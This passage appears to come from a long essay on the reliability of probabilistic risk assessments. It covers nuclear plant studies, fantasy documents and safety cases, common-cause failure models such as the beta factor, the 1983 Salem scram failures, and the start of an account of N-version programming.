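In 1988 the NRC told owners to examine their plants for weaknesses. All of them chose to do so with a PRA, and by 2000 every American plant had its own. Lochbaum reviewed these studies in August 2000 and argued that the plants they describe are much better than the real ones.

Lochbaum's main criticism is that the studies assume a plant meets every regulatory requirement and has no design faults. Owners reported 1,473 violations in 1997 alone, and NRC staff counted 3,540 design errors between 1985 and 1994, about one a day. Nine reactors stood idle throughout 1997 while their owners repaired safety equipment, and each had a study that assumed the plant complied with the rules. According to Lochbaum, the studies also assume that equipment does not wear out with age and that the reactor vessel cannot break, though Rasmussen's team had estimated the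 probability of a break. The studies cover only damage to the core, so they leave out accidents in the spent fuel pools.

A count of violations does not measure how wrong the results are. Many violations presumably have little to do with severe accidents, and the studies do allow for random equipment failures. Design errors are more worrying, because a single one can disable two redundant pumps. Lochbaum is probably right that ignoring design errors makes the estimates too low, but he admits that nobody knows by how much.

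He makes a similar charge about human error. Researchers at a government laboratory in Idaho examined 20 operating events and found that human performance contributed over 90 percent of their importance on average, whereas it accounts for only 5 to 8 percent of the risk in the plant studies. The figures are not quite comparable, because the laboratory's comes from events in which something had already gone wrong, while the plant studies cover every accident on their list.

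The regulator had already conceded that risk assessments did not cover design failures. When Shirley Jackson, who chaired the NRC, asked at a meeting in January 1999 how the agency dealt with such failures, its director of research, Ashok Thadani, called the omission "a recognized weakness". He regarded a design failure as a blunder, not a random event, and saw nothing to treat probabilistically because a plant either has one or does not. That makes sense if a probability has to be a frequency. But the defenders of these studies say it is a degree of belief, and on that view analysts who know that somebody finds a design error almost every day can hardly put the chance of one at zero.

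### Twin plants with different numbers

Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri share a standard Westinghouse design, down to the room numbers. At Callaway, the most likely route to core damage was a burst pipe that floods Room 3101, which houses electrical equipment. The Wolf Creek study rated a flood in its Room 3101 ten times less likely to damage the core. A small coolant leak ranked fifth among the dangers at Callaway and eighteenth at Wolf Creek, where it was supposedly 20 times less likely to damage the core.

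Two sets of analysts disagreed here about the ranking itself, which counts against the argument that a study can rank scenarios correctly even if its total is wrong. However, Lochbaum compares single events rather than each plant's total core damage frequency, and differences in how the owners run the plants could explain some of the gap.

His next pair, Indian Point 2 and 3, is weaker evidence. The units stand side by side, and the core damage frequency was 27 percent higher for unit 3 than for unit 2, a much smaller difference than the factor of five that the Lewis group had thought too small. The owner of unit 3 replied that the two teams had divided the work differently between event trees and fault trees, and that the results were "basically similar though significant differences do exist".

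The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) estimated that core damage would occur once in 26,525 years at Sequoyah and once in 3,030 years at its newer sister plant, Watts Bar. TVA did both studies, so the difference cannot be due to different owners. The Watts Bar figure missed the NRC's goal, but TVA later revised it to once in 12,500 years, which met the goal. Lochbaum suspects that TVA adjusted the number until it passed. TVA may just as well have replaced cautious first guesses with better data, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which happened.

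His most direct evidence is about a backup system at boiling water reactors, which injects a liquid to stop the chain reaction if the control rods fail. The owner of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania estimated that the system would fail once in 16,666 attempts. At the usual rate of testing, the 35 American reactors of this type should together have one failure every 40 to 119 years. A quick search of NRC files turned up three reports of failures in 20 months. At FitzPatrick and at Susquehanna itself, both of the system's pumps were inoperable. At Big Rock Point, workers dismantling the plant found a severed pipe that had disabled the system for at least 13 years.

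Equipment can be called "inoperable" merely because it falls short of its specification, so two of the three cases may be less serious than they sound. The severed pipe is harder to dismiss. Calculations like the NRC staff's assume that the next test will reveal a hidden fault, but the tests at Big Rock Point evidently did not.

Lochbaum blamed much of this on missing standards, because the NRC had not defined core damage. The NRC's 2004 guide and a 2008 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers have since addressed that complaint, at least formally.

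### Whether anyone has shown that the method works

Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, doubt that such standards are enough, because it still takes an expert to judge whether a study meets them. They think quantitative risk assessment, done well, probably makes systems safer, but admit they cannot show it.

Rae and colleagues separate three claims that people make for the method. The strongest is that the total risk figure is accurate enough to base decisions on. A method can be accurate only if different people who use it get similar answers. Researchers have tested this by giving several teams the same data about the same plant and asking them to estimate how likely a gas release was to kill civilians. The teams' answers commonly differed by more than a factor of a thousand, and at the extreme by a factor of a million. Rae and colleagues conclude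 that the claim of accuracy is false.

That seems slightly too strong. Most of those teams' estimates must have been badly wrong, but the teams could choose their own methods, and the accident was a gas release, not a core melt. The exercises show that a figure isn't trustworthy just because competent people calculated it. They don't show whether some studies done under stricter rules come close to the right figure.

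A more modest claim is that putting numbers on risk improves safety more than similar work without numbers does. Apostolakis argues roughly this, and many practitioners believe it, but Rae and colleagues found no controlled comparison that tests it. The weakest claim is that these studies are of some use. Rae and colleagues find this plausible but a poor defence, because the studies are expensive and the money could go to other safety work.

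Rae and colleagues also try to give reviewers explicit criteria for telling good studies from bad ones. They collected flaws from the literature, published peer reviews and their own experience, and sorted them into a "maturity model". To reach a given level, a study must be free of the flaws listed for every level below it.

| Level | What it means | Examples of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| One: unrepeatable | A reader cannot work out how the analysts got their result | Missing sources, unclear methods, unstated scope |
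| Two: invalid | Errors in the analysis outweigh the uncertainty it was meant to measure | Human error or natural disasters left out, no peer review |
| Three: valid but inaccurate | Errors are about as large as that uncertainty | False assumptions of independence, poorly chosen data |
| Four: accurate but challengeable | Competent people still disagree, and current science cannot settle it | Disputed data, assumptions that nobody can confirm or reject |
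| Ω: ideal | The study withstands any criticism | None (the authors think no study can get here) |

The Reactor Safety Study might not get past Level One under this scheme, because Lewis and colleagues found it very hard to follow any calculation through the report. They still learned a lot from it, so a study can be worth having even at a low level.

The placement of some flaws is debatable. In the authors' experience, mishandled dependence is the most common flaw in probability calculations, yet they put it at Level Three, among errors that are unlikely to dominate the result. Their worst example suggests that it can dominate. Analysts had put the chance that a mechanical containment system would fail at 10<sup>-72</sup>, because they assumed that its twelve restraining bolts would fail independently. That is the result if each bolt has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. If there were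 even a one-in-a-billion chance that a bad batch of steel would break all twelve, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 10<sup>63</sup>. Level Two includes a check for obviously unrealistic results, which would catch this error but could miss one that produced a less absurd number. The authors call the model a hypothesis that still needs evaluation.

They also tell reviewers to be suspicious of estimates that are close to a target, citing the Lewis review. Lewis and colleagues described "a pervasive regulatory influence" on the choice of uncertain numbers, but listed it among the reasons the probabilities might be too high.

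The criticisms about the control rods, the relief valves at Browns Ferry, the twelve bolts and design errors that defeat redundant equipment concern dependence. Those about the neglect of fires, ageing and spent fuel, and about the frequency cut-off in the NRC's 2012 analyses, concern completeness. The rest concern testing. Analysts disagreed with one another about the twin plants and in the gas-release exercises, and the operating record of the backup shutdown system seems to contradict the estimate.

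## The case that these studies mainly reassure

Other critics question why risk studies are produced more than whether their numbers are right. They argue that organisations with dangerous plants, ships or aircraft write these studies mainly to show that the danger is under control, and would write them even if nobody could know the risk. If so, readers learn little from a favourable study, because the organisation would have produced one whether or not the danger was under control.

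### Plans for disasters that nobody can manage

The sociologist Lee Clarke, in *Mission Improbable* (1999), calls such papers "fantasy documents". He writes about plans to evacuate Long Island after a nuclear accident, to clean up enormous oil spills and to deliver the mail after a nuclear war. The postal plan, according to Guillén's (2001) review of the book, specified who would replace whom in case of death and what transport would be left. Members of a congressional committee that examined the plan in the early 1980s asked which survivors would be writing or reading letters.

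The idea came to Clarke after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, as he recalls in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, written during the BP oil spill of 2010. The oil industry had claimed it could handle a spill of 8.4 million gallons, or 200,000 barrels. The breakdown in its documents is for a spill of 4,000 barrels, a fiftieth of that size. Skimmers would collect 1,000 barrels and crews would recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore, for a recovery rate of 63 percent. Most of the rest would evaporate or disperse. Clarke would call 20 percent a success, and he says nobody has ever achieved it on open water. The planners had taken assumptions that work for small spills on sheltered water and applied them to a large one.

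Fault trees also extrapolate, using data on pumps and valves to estimate the chance of a melted core. But Rasmussen's team adjusted its data for reactor conditions and checked some of its predictions. Clarke found no similar adjustments or checks in the Alaskan plans.

Lee Clarke criticizes documents that assume the safeguards will work, whereas a joint-failure scenario assumes they will fail. In a later book, *Worst Cases*, he asks people to think more about what could happen and less about how likely it is. WASH-740 comes close to what he wants, and it alarmed many people. His argument is therefore a better criticism of the small probabilities that analysts attach to a scenario than of the scenario itself.

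According to Guillén, Clarke wavers over whether fantasy documents do harm, sometimes treating them as paperwork that leaves daily work unchanged and sometimes arguing that they make organisations less vigilant. Guillén suspects that they do reduce vigilance.

### How the calculations survive an accident

The meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, which followed an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011, offer some evidence that reassurance does harm. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) argues that governments had prepared so little for a meltdown because experts had assured them that the chance was negligible. The plant's emergency plans did not mention cooling the core with seawater, and workers had to borrow torches from nearby homes to read the gauges. The problem was not limited to Japan. The NRC, the US regulator, had guidelines for severe accidents but did not require training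 in them. However, plants may also neglect emergency planning because it costs money.

Downer mainly wants to know why people still trust the calculations after an accident. One figure often quoted before 2011 put a severe accident at once in 100,000 years of a reactor's operation. He finds four ways in which people protected such figures after Fukushima:

- *Nothing failed.* The American Nuclear Society wrote that Fukushima "could actually be considered a 'success'", given a natural disaster that the designers had not considered.
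- *Other plants are different.* Commentators pointed to the age of the reactors or to the habits of Japanese regulators.
- *People broke the rules.* Newspapers reported that the operator, TEPCO, had covered up breaches for years.
- *We have fixed it.* The NRC found that its own assessments did not give enough weight to threats to emergency generators, and began to revise them.

Downer grants that each of these excuses has some truth in it. But a tsunami higher than the design allowed for can excuse only the designers. A probabilistic risk assessment is supposed to cover accidents beyond the design basis, so the analysts can't use the same excuse unless they said they had left out floods. Blaming broken rules also weakens the case for the estimate. If it holds only when everyone obeys the rules, nobody should quote it as the risk of a real plant.

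The larger difficulty is that at least one of the four will fit almost any accident, so someone who can choose among them afterwards almost never has to count an accident against the method. Downer accepts that the calculations for Fukushima could in theory have been right and Japan very unlucky, but points out that the accident should still lower our confidence in them. He does not think the experts are simply lying, and in a companion paper he recommends tempering charges of deception by recognising how ambiguous complex technical claims are.

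### What officials wanted from the Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study at first seems to have been meant to reassure. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC, called the earlier WASH-740 study an "albatross around our necks". Wellock follows the agency's internal debate through the notebook of Tom Murley, a staff member assigned to help Rasmussen. In Murley's summary, the general manager, R. E. Hollingsworth, thought the new study would "bury WASH-740". James Schlesinger, Ray's predecessor, hoped it would show that existing designs were far more cautious than necessary.

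Commissioner James Ramey feared the opposite. He remembered the update of 1964–65 and did not want Rasmussen to look at consequences until he had convincing probabilities. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he joked. He also added a section comparing nuclear risks with those of cars, aeroplanes and elevators. That section became the executive summary that Lewis and colleagues later criticised.

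Ramey gave in at the end of May 1973, when Rasmussen offered a rough figure of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. The figure was mostly judgement, since the team had done little work on its fault trees. In September Rasmussen told Congress that he expected a "fairly favorable" report. The AEC was under pressure to explain why its environmental impact statements left out the worst accidents. It now relied on the study's results before it had them, writing in the statements that the study would address the probability of such accidents.

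The August 1974 draft put the overall probability of an accident at 1 in 17,000, nearly sixty times higher than Rasmussen's rough figure of one in a million. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because Rasmussen's covered only meltdowns that seriously harmed people's health. But officials had long believed that the probability of any meltdown was one in a million, and Wellock writes that the new estimate dispelled that belief.

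The number in the draft does not support the critics, although the motives and early promises do. People who only wanted to please the commissioners would have been unlikely to produce it. Some of those involved had never wanted the study merely to reassure. Hanauer told Rasmussen that consequences without probabilities would just be "another WASH-740", and Saul Levine hoped that the method would settle technical disputes such as the one over failed scrams. Wellock concludes that the AEC conceived the study as a public relations tool and that it "revealed what they did not know". As the NRC's historian, he may be inclined towards a favorable account, but readers can check the number in the draft.

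Still, only the frequency was bad news, and the AEC could publish it alongside reassuring death tolls. It had withheld the 1964–65 update, in which the bad news was about deaths. Nobody knows what it would have done with a study that was alarming about both frequency and deaths.

### Safety work that leaves beliefs where they were

The people who do reassuring work are often sincere. In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) try to explain how sincere people can end up doing such work. They distinguish assessment (finding out how safe something is) from assurance (demonstrating its safety to others). Most safety analysis is meant to do both. They call an activity "probatively blind" if it gives people more confidence in safety than is justified by what they learn from it about real problems.

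They used the official reports on four accidents to list the safety activities that came before each one. They kept the activities that people had carried out and expected to learn from, and that could have revealed a cause of the accident, but that did not change what the decision-makers believed.

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003 after a piece of foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing. Before an earlier flight, a report had given a 99 percent probability that no foam would come off that part of the tank. The analysts had left out several known losses and had counted flights with no record of foam loss as flights with no loss. Investigators later put the chance of a loss at 10 percent rather than 1 percent. During the last flight, engineers ran a computer model that predicted dangerous damage to the wing, but they judged the damage acceptable because they believed the model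 exaggerated it.

On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, the crew checked a cement seal by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. If the pressure rose again, the seal was leaking. The pressure rose repeatedly, which the crew attributed to a "bladder effect" that nobody had heard of before. They then ran a different test on a smaller pipe and counted it as a pass, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high.

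Rae and Alexander suggest that such things happen when people already believe the system is safe, when success means not finding problems, or when a project has no time or money left to fix anything. They offer these cautiously, as hypotheses, which seems right because they looked only at accidents and so cannot say how often the same conditions exist in organisations whose safety work does catch problems.

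Their definition could also make a thorough and honest check look blind. If a system is safe and everyone already thinks so, such a check will leave beliefs unchanged. The test should be whether the check would have changed anyone's mind if the system had been unsafe.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe.

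Eighteen months earlier, the Nimrod had received a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The defence company BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence wrote it, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser, according to an extract from the official inquiry published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led that inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. In a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, Haddon-Cave calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. He blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

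Rae and Alexander add that the people involved saw the work beforehand as a chance to document the "high level of corporate confidence" in the aircraft. People who write such a case look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and they will find plenty in an aircraft that has flown for decades.

But Haddon-Cave thought a good safety case could have worked. In a paragraph of the Review reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he writes that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, though that is easier to say after the fire. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger. Rae and Alexander think a new name for a common practice would cause confusion, but they agree that authors should look for danger.

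### How to tell evidence from reassurance

A favourable report is evidence of safety only to the extent that a safe system is more likely than an unsafe one to receive it. Suppose that, of 1,000 systems of some kind, 800 are safe and 200 are not. Analysts study all of them and pass 760 of the safe ones, or 95 percent.

If 800 of 1,000 systems are safe and analysts pass 95 percent of those, 760 safe systems get a favourable report. If the analysts also pass 90 percent of the unsafe systems, that adds 180, so 760 of the 940 systems with a favourable report are safe, or about 81 percent. A reader who started at 80 percent has learned almost nothing. If the analysts pass only 30 percent of the unsafe systems, that adds 60, so 760 of 820 are safe, or about 93 percent.

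| Chance that the system is safe | Unsafe systems pass 90% of the time | Unsafe systems pass 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the study | 80% | 80% |
| After a favourable report | 81% | 93% |
| After an unfavourable report | 67% | 22% |

In general, the odds that the system is safe are multiplied by

P(favourable report given safe) / P(favourable report given unsafe)

In the example, the odds start at 4 to 1, and the ratio is about 1.06 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. The report's writing quality, length and cost are not in the formula, so they matter only if they make unsafe systems less likely to pass.

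The same arithmetic shows how repeated testing weakens a favourable report as evidence of safety. Suppose that unsafe systems pass 30 percent of the time, but the sponsor may repeat an unfavourable study once and show readers only a favourable result. If the second attempt has the same chance of passing as the first, 51 percent of unsafe systems get a favourable report, as do nearly all safe ones. A reader who doesn't know about the first attempt will put the chance that the system is safe at 93 percent, when it is about 89 percent. With three attempts, it is 86 percent.

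Several approvals may also be worth no more than one if they all rest on the same evidence. Before the Boeing 787 entered service, the battery maker GS Yuasa drove a nail through a single cell and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to the others. Thales, which designed the system around the battery, used the maker's figures in its fault trees. Boeing accepted Thales's analysis, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted Boeing's. In January 2013, within the fleet's first 52,000 flight hours, overheating spread from cell to cell in two batteries. If a reader is 80 percent confident that a system is safe, a favorable study that would pass every safe system and 30 percent of unsafe ones should raise that confidence to 93 percent. Four independent studies of this kind would raise it to over 99 percent, but if the last three only repeat the first, it should stay at 93.

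Nobody knows what share of unsafe systems pass a given kind of study. Accident reports cannot provide this number, because they cover unsafe systems that passed but not those that somebody stopped. A reader has to look instead for signs that an unsafe system would have had trouble passing.

It is a good sign if a study's analysts said beforehand what result would count as failure. On the Deepwater Horizon, the well would have failed its pressure test if the test's criteria had been applied strictly. But fixed criteria do not help much if analysts can adjust the inputs. The Boeing 787's batteries had to meet strict numerical targets, and the analysts met them on paper by assuming that a fault would stay in one cell.

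The reviewers must also be able to say no. A reviewer who can delay a project, and has done so before, is more useful than one who can only comment. QinetiQ's position as independent adviser did not prevent the Nimrod safety case from failing. In 2009, Australian officials held risk workshops for a scheme that paid for home insulation, but they treated its starting date as non-negotiable. Training and workplace safety were early concerns but later disappeared from the list of risks, and four installers died within a few months.

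The most direct sign that these studies do more than reassure is a record of studies that stopped or changed something. The monthly valve tests that Rasmussen's team recommended at Surry would count, provided that someone acted on the recommendation. It also matters what the studies caught, because a check can reject some items and still miss the defects that matter. GS Yuasa scanned every battery for defects and rejected just under 1 percent, but investigators later found that the scanner's settings were too coarse to show the defects in question.

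### Studies that do both

Defenders can reply that a study may both reassure people and inform them. Rae and Alexander themselves call this double role "normal and necessary", because customers, managers and regulators all need someone to show them that a system is safe. Rae and colleagues surveyed real risk assessments and found that their stated purposes included responding to public concern and finding ways to improve a design. A plant's owner may commission a study to get a licence and then learn from it that a pump needs a second power supply.

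These studies often give engineers the uncertainties but give the public only the conclusion. Downer describes a 2010 meeting of NASA and the NRC at which engineers discussed the limits of their models quite frankly. But the summary of the meeting warned that too much detail "may erode decisionmaker confidence". NRC guidelines from 2004 advised staff not to tell the public "I cannot guarantee".

The likelihood test therefore works better on single claims than on whole studies. The AEC's leaders did not want to hear that core melts were much more frequent than they had thought, and hardly anyone expected small leaks to matter more than large ones. Analysts trying to please had no reason to report either finding, so both are fairly good evidence that the analysis produced them. The claim that reactors pose very little risk to the public compared with cars and aeroplanes may also be true, but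 it would probably have appeared in the summary either way, because the commissioners had wanted that comparison from the start.

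## Whether safeguards fail independently

Much of the dispute over these probabilities is about how likely a second safeguard is to fail once the first has failed. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. If they always fail together, both fail once in 1,000 demands. The individual failure rates are the same in both cases, so testing each safeguard on its own, however often, cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

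The joint probability can be zero if the two safeguards never fail at the same time. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, gives an example of helpful dependence in which two machines heat or shake each other, so when one is down for repair the other runs in better conditions. Harmful dependence is usually more relevant in risk studies, so analysts tend to treat independence as the lower limit on the joint probability. That still leaves a thousandfold range for two safeguards and a millionfold range for three.

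Identical equipment often fails together because the same person works on it. *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* (Samanta and Mitra, 1981) describes a reactor whose auxiliary feedwater system has three sets of pump valves. Workers test the pumps one after another every month under the same general procedure, and someone who leaves the first set of valves closed is more likely to leave the others closed too. This error mattered more to the chance of a core melt after an ordinary disturbance than any other human error of its kind. Monthly tests reveal faults sooner, but each round also gives one worker the chance to disable every pump.

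### The beta factor and the geometric mean

The simplest way to allow for shared causes is the beta-factor model, which an analyst named Fleming developed at the reactor company Gulf General Atomics. It assumes that a share β of each safeguard's failures comes from causes that disable all the safeguards at once, and that the rest are independent. With β = 0.05, the two safeguards above fail together with probability

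(0.05 × 0.001) + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 5.1 × 10<sup>-5</sup>

Even if only one failure in twenty has a shared cause, the probability that two identical safeguards both fail is 5.1 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, about fifty times the figure for independence. A third identical safeguard hardly helps, because it reduces only the chance that the safeguards all fail from separate causes. The total falls to 5.0 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, whereas under independence a third safeguard would make the accident a thousand times rarer.

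Rasmussen's team used a different method in the Reactor Safety Study. It took independence as the lower limit and complete dependence as the upper one, and then judged where between them the answer lay. For failures that seemed loosely linked, it multiplied the two limits and took the square root, which is their geometric mean:

√(10<sup>-6</sup> × 10<sup>-3</sup>) ≈ 3.2 × 10<sup>-5</sup>

| Assumption | Both of two fail | All of three fail |
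|---|---|---|
| Independence | 10<sup>-6</sup> | 10<sup>-9</sup> |
| Geometric mean | 3.2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| Beta factor, β = 0.05 | 5.1 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 5.0 × 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| Complete dependence | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 10<sup>-3</sup> |

The geometric mean and the beta factor roughly agree for two safeguards, but only by luck, since they differ fiftyfold for three.

The geometric mean, which Lewis and colleagues found arbitrary, uses no data on how often safeguards fail together. Samanta and Mitra add that it underestimates joint failures more and more as the equipment gets better, because the lower limit drops so fast. For two identical safeguards that each fail with probability *p*, the method puts the chance that the second fails after the first at √*p*. If each fails one time in 100, that chance is one in 10. If a manufacturer makes them a hundred times more reliable,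 it drops to one in 100, even if nobody has done anything about shared causes. It seems at least as likely that the chance would rise, because engineers who eliminate random wear may leave the design errors in place, and a larger share of the remaining failures would then be joint ones.

The beta factor does use data on joint failures, but the choice of β is open to dispute. Fleming and a colleague estimated it for six types of component and got values between 0.1 and 0.2. They thought the similarity of these values might make β a more fundamental measure than the rate of shared-cause failures. Even Apostolakis called that argument "not acceptable". He also objected that the model assumes failures occur at a steady rate over time, so it doesn't strictly apply to equipment that fails when called on, as in the example above. Analysts who have no data can use a checklist in an international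 standard, IEC 61508. It has about 40 yes-or-no questions on matters such as physical separation and staff training, and gives a β between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and for the devices that act on their signals. Across that range, the joint probability for the two safeguards rises from about 1.1 × 10<sup>-5</sup> to 10<sup>-4</sup>.

Rausand points out two further oddities in the model. It assumes that a failure disables either one safeguard or all of them, so it cannot describe an event that disables two of four pumps. It also keeps the total failure rate fixed, so if a plant removes a shared cause and the analyst lowers β, the model counts the prevented joint failures as additional independent ones.

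### Counting events by size and by cause

The alpha-factor model can represent a cause that disables two pumps in a group of four but not the other two. Analysts count the events in which exactly one, two, three or four pumps failed. Each alpha factor is the share of events in which a given number of pumps failed.

The counts for American reactors come from a database of failure reports that the NRC maintains. It records 434 shared-cause events from 1997 to 2020, but few remain in each category once analysts divide them by type of equipment and way of failing. Analysts therefore start from an average over many kinds of equipment and adjust it with the data they have on the pump or valve in question, so the result is mostly the average when they have very little data.

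*Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) gives an average of 0.0205 for a pair of components, which means that about one failure event in fifty disables both. Because each joint event disables two components instead of one, shared causes account for about 4 percent of component failures, close to the β of 0.05 in the example.

They are about a newer variant of the method that also sorts events by cause. It was meant for judging how serious an actual failure at a plant was, when investigators usually know the cause. The factor varies widely by cause. For extreme environmental stress, the factor for a pair was 0.219, ten times the average. If every failure of the two safeguards had that kind of cause, they would fail together about once in 2,800 demands, compared with once in 24,000 using the average factor.

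Wishart and colleagues nevertheless think that analysts should take these events out of the common-cause data and model the failures as consequences of the initiating event. Debris that clogs a plant's water intake, for instance, both starts the accident and disables the equipment meant to deal with it. A model that spreads such failures evenly over all accidents overestimates the probability of joint failure when the intake is clear and underestimates it when the intake is clogged.

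The data on causes are also weak. The database accepts only one cause per event, usually the most immediate one, but failures can have several. One pump failed because of humidity from a steam leak, which reached the controls because maintenance workers had not sealed a cabinet properly. Analysts recorded an unknown cause for about 438 independent failures but only two joint ones, probably because they investigate joint failures more closely. The error factor is above 20 for about a quarter of the entries and above 10,000 for 5 percent. A factor of 20 means roughly that the true value could be anywhere from a twentieth of the central estimate to twenty times it. Wishart and colleagues would delete every entry with an error factor above 20 and get any numbers still needed in another way, such as by asking experts. That is a sensible response to bad data, but part of the newest method then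 depends on judgement, as the geometric mean did.

### Reactors that fail to shut down

The dispute over failed scrams shows how much estimates can differ when their assumptions differ. General Electric estimated a failure probability of 2.4 × 10<sup>-15</sup> per demand, and the AEC staff estimated 10<sup>-3</sup>, about 400 billion times higher. If five independent barriers each fail once in 1,000 demands, the probability that all five fail together is about 10<sup>-15</sup>, so multiplying enough probabilities can produce a very small number even for ordinary equipment, as in the estimate for the twelve bolts. Wellock quotes a consultant to the AEC's safeguards committee who found the staff's figure "entirely reasonable" and the company's "entirely unreasonable".

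NRC staff later expected each reactor to have five to eight disturbances a year that would have serious consequences if the shutdown failed, compared with Epler's count of about one. If shutdowns failed at the AEC staff's rate, 100 reactors would then have such an accident every year or two. The Reactor Safety Study put the failure rate between the two competing estimates, at 3.6 × 10<sup>-5</sup> per demand for a Westinghouse reactor, with an upper bound of 10<sup>-4</sup>.

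On 22 February 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey was starting up, at 20 percent power, when the water in a steam generator fell low enough to trigger an automatic shutdown signal. Two circuit breakers in series carry the current that holds the control rods out of the core. The rods drop if either breaker opens, but neither opened. The control room supervisor had already noticed the problem and ordered a manual shutdown, which worked about three seconds later.

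The operators gave the manual shutdown command so soon that nobody noticed the automatic one had failed. A computer had recorded the time of every event, but the staff who reviewed the printout checked only the order of events. They restarted the reactor, and on 25 February, at 12 percent power, both breakers failed again. This time the operators took 25 seconds to shut it down. According to *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* (1983), no American commercial plant had previously failed to shut down automatically on a valid signal.

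Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The automatic signal used only one, which released a latch when it lost voltage. The manual command also used the other, the shunt trip. The latch mechanism had jammed in both breakers, and NRC's *Issue 75* attributes this to excessive wear from improper maintenance. The NRC (1983), replying to questions from Senator Joseph Biden, said that someone at the plant had wrongly classified recent maintenance on the breakers as unrelated to safety. One commissioner, John Ahearne, wanted the reply to add that a Westinghouse representative had guided work on them in January without knowing of the relevant bulletins. Only one breaker was needed, but the same poor maintenance disabled both. The shunt trip worked both times because it was a different kind of device.

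Suppose American reactors had called for 10,000 automatic shutdowns by then, or ten per reactor each year over 1,000 reactor-years. The true number may be somewhat different, but only a very different number would change the conclusion about the smallest estimate.

| Estimate per demand | Expected failures in 10,000 demands | Chance of at least one | Chance of no more than one |
|---|---|---|---|
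| General Electric: 2.4 × 10<sup>-15</sup> | 0.00000000002 | 1 in 40 billion | almost certain |
| Reactor Safety Study: 3.6 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 0.36 | 30% | 95% |
| AEC staff: 10<sup>-3</sup> | 10 | almost certain | 0.05% |

Even one failure is enough to rule out a rate of 2.4 × 10<sup>-15</sup> for reactors like Salem's. General Electric could have replied that its reactors had a different shutdown system, and that two failures at a Westinghouse plant didn't measure how often General Electric's system would fail. But the company would then have needed to show that the chance of something like a maintenance error disabling all of the system's redundant parts was no more than a few in a thousand trillion.

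The Salem failures don't confirm the staff's figure either. At 10<sup>-3</sup> there should have been about ten failures. The two at Salem are better counted as one, because the second happened only after everybody had missed the first. The count could also be too low. The first failure was discovered only when the breakers failed again, and other plants may have had failures that went unnoticed because an operator acted quickly. Still, as an average for all plants, 10<sup>-3</sup> looks too high by a factor of ten or more.

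The NRC's staff had been using a failure rate of 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> for shutdown systems, and the NRC told Biden that the events at Salem would roughly double that estimate. It also knew of partial failures at a rate of about 10<sup>-4</sup> per demand. It warned that plants probably differ more than the studies implied, because maintenance differs. An average rate is therefore a limited guide to any particular reactor. At Salem in that week of February, for example, the chance that the automatic shutdown would fail was close to one.

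*LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later NRC analysis, uses the standard model of the shutdown system, in which the first breaker has a 0.0015 chance of failing. If it fails, the second has a 0.19 chance of failing too. The chance that both fail is therefore 2.8 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, over a hundred times what it would be if they failed independently. The model also assumes that operators fail to shut the reactor down by hand one time in ten, so the overall chance that shutdown fails is 2.8 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, almost exactly the figure the staff had used before Salem. Given that both breakers had failed, the analysts estimated the chance of core damage at 0.0023 for each of the two events.

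After Salem, the plant's owner changed the wiring so that the automatic signal also operates the shunt trip. NRC staff recommended a rule on failed shutdowns, although the most frequent comment on the proposal was that no rule was needed. For some pressurised water reactors, the rule extended the requirement for a second, different shutdown system to include the breakers.

### Programs written separately

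Using different equipment helps only if different designers make different mistakes. In the 1980s, many software engineers assumed they did. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, three mediocre programs can outperform one very good one. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish railways used two for signals near Gothenburg. The signals turned red whenever the two programs disagreed. Neither arrangement catches an error that both programs share.

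Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested the independence assumption directly. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared every result with that of a 28th program, which had already been tested on several million cases.

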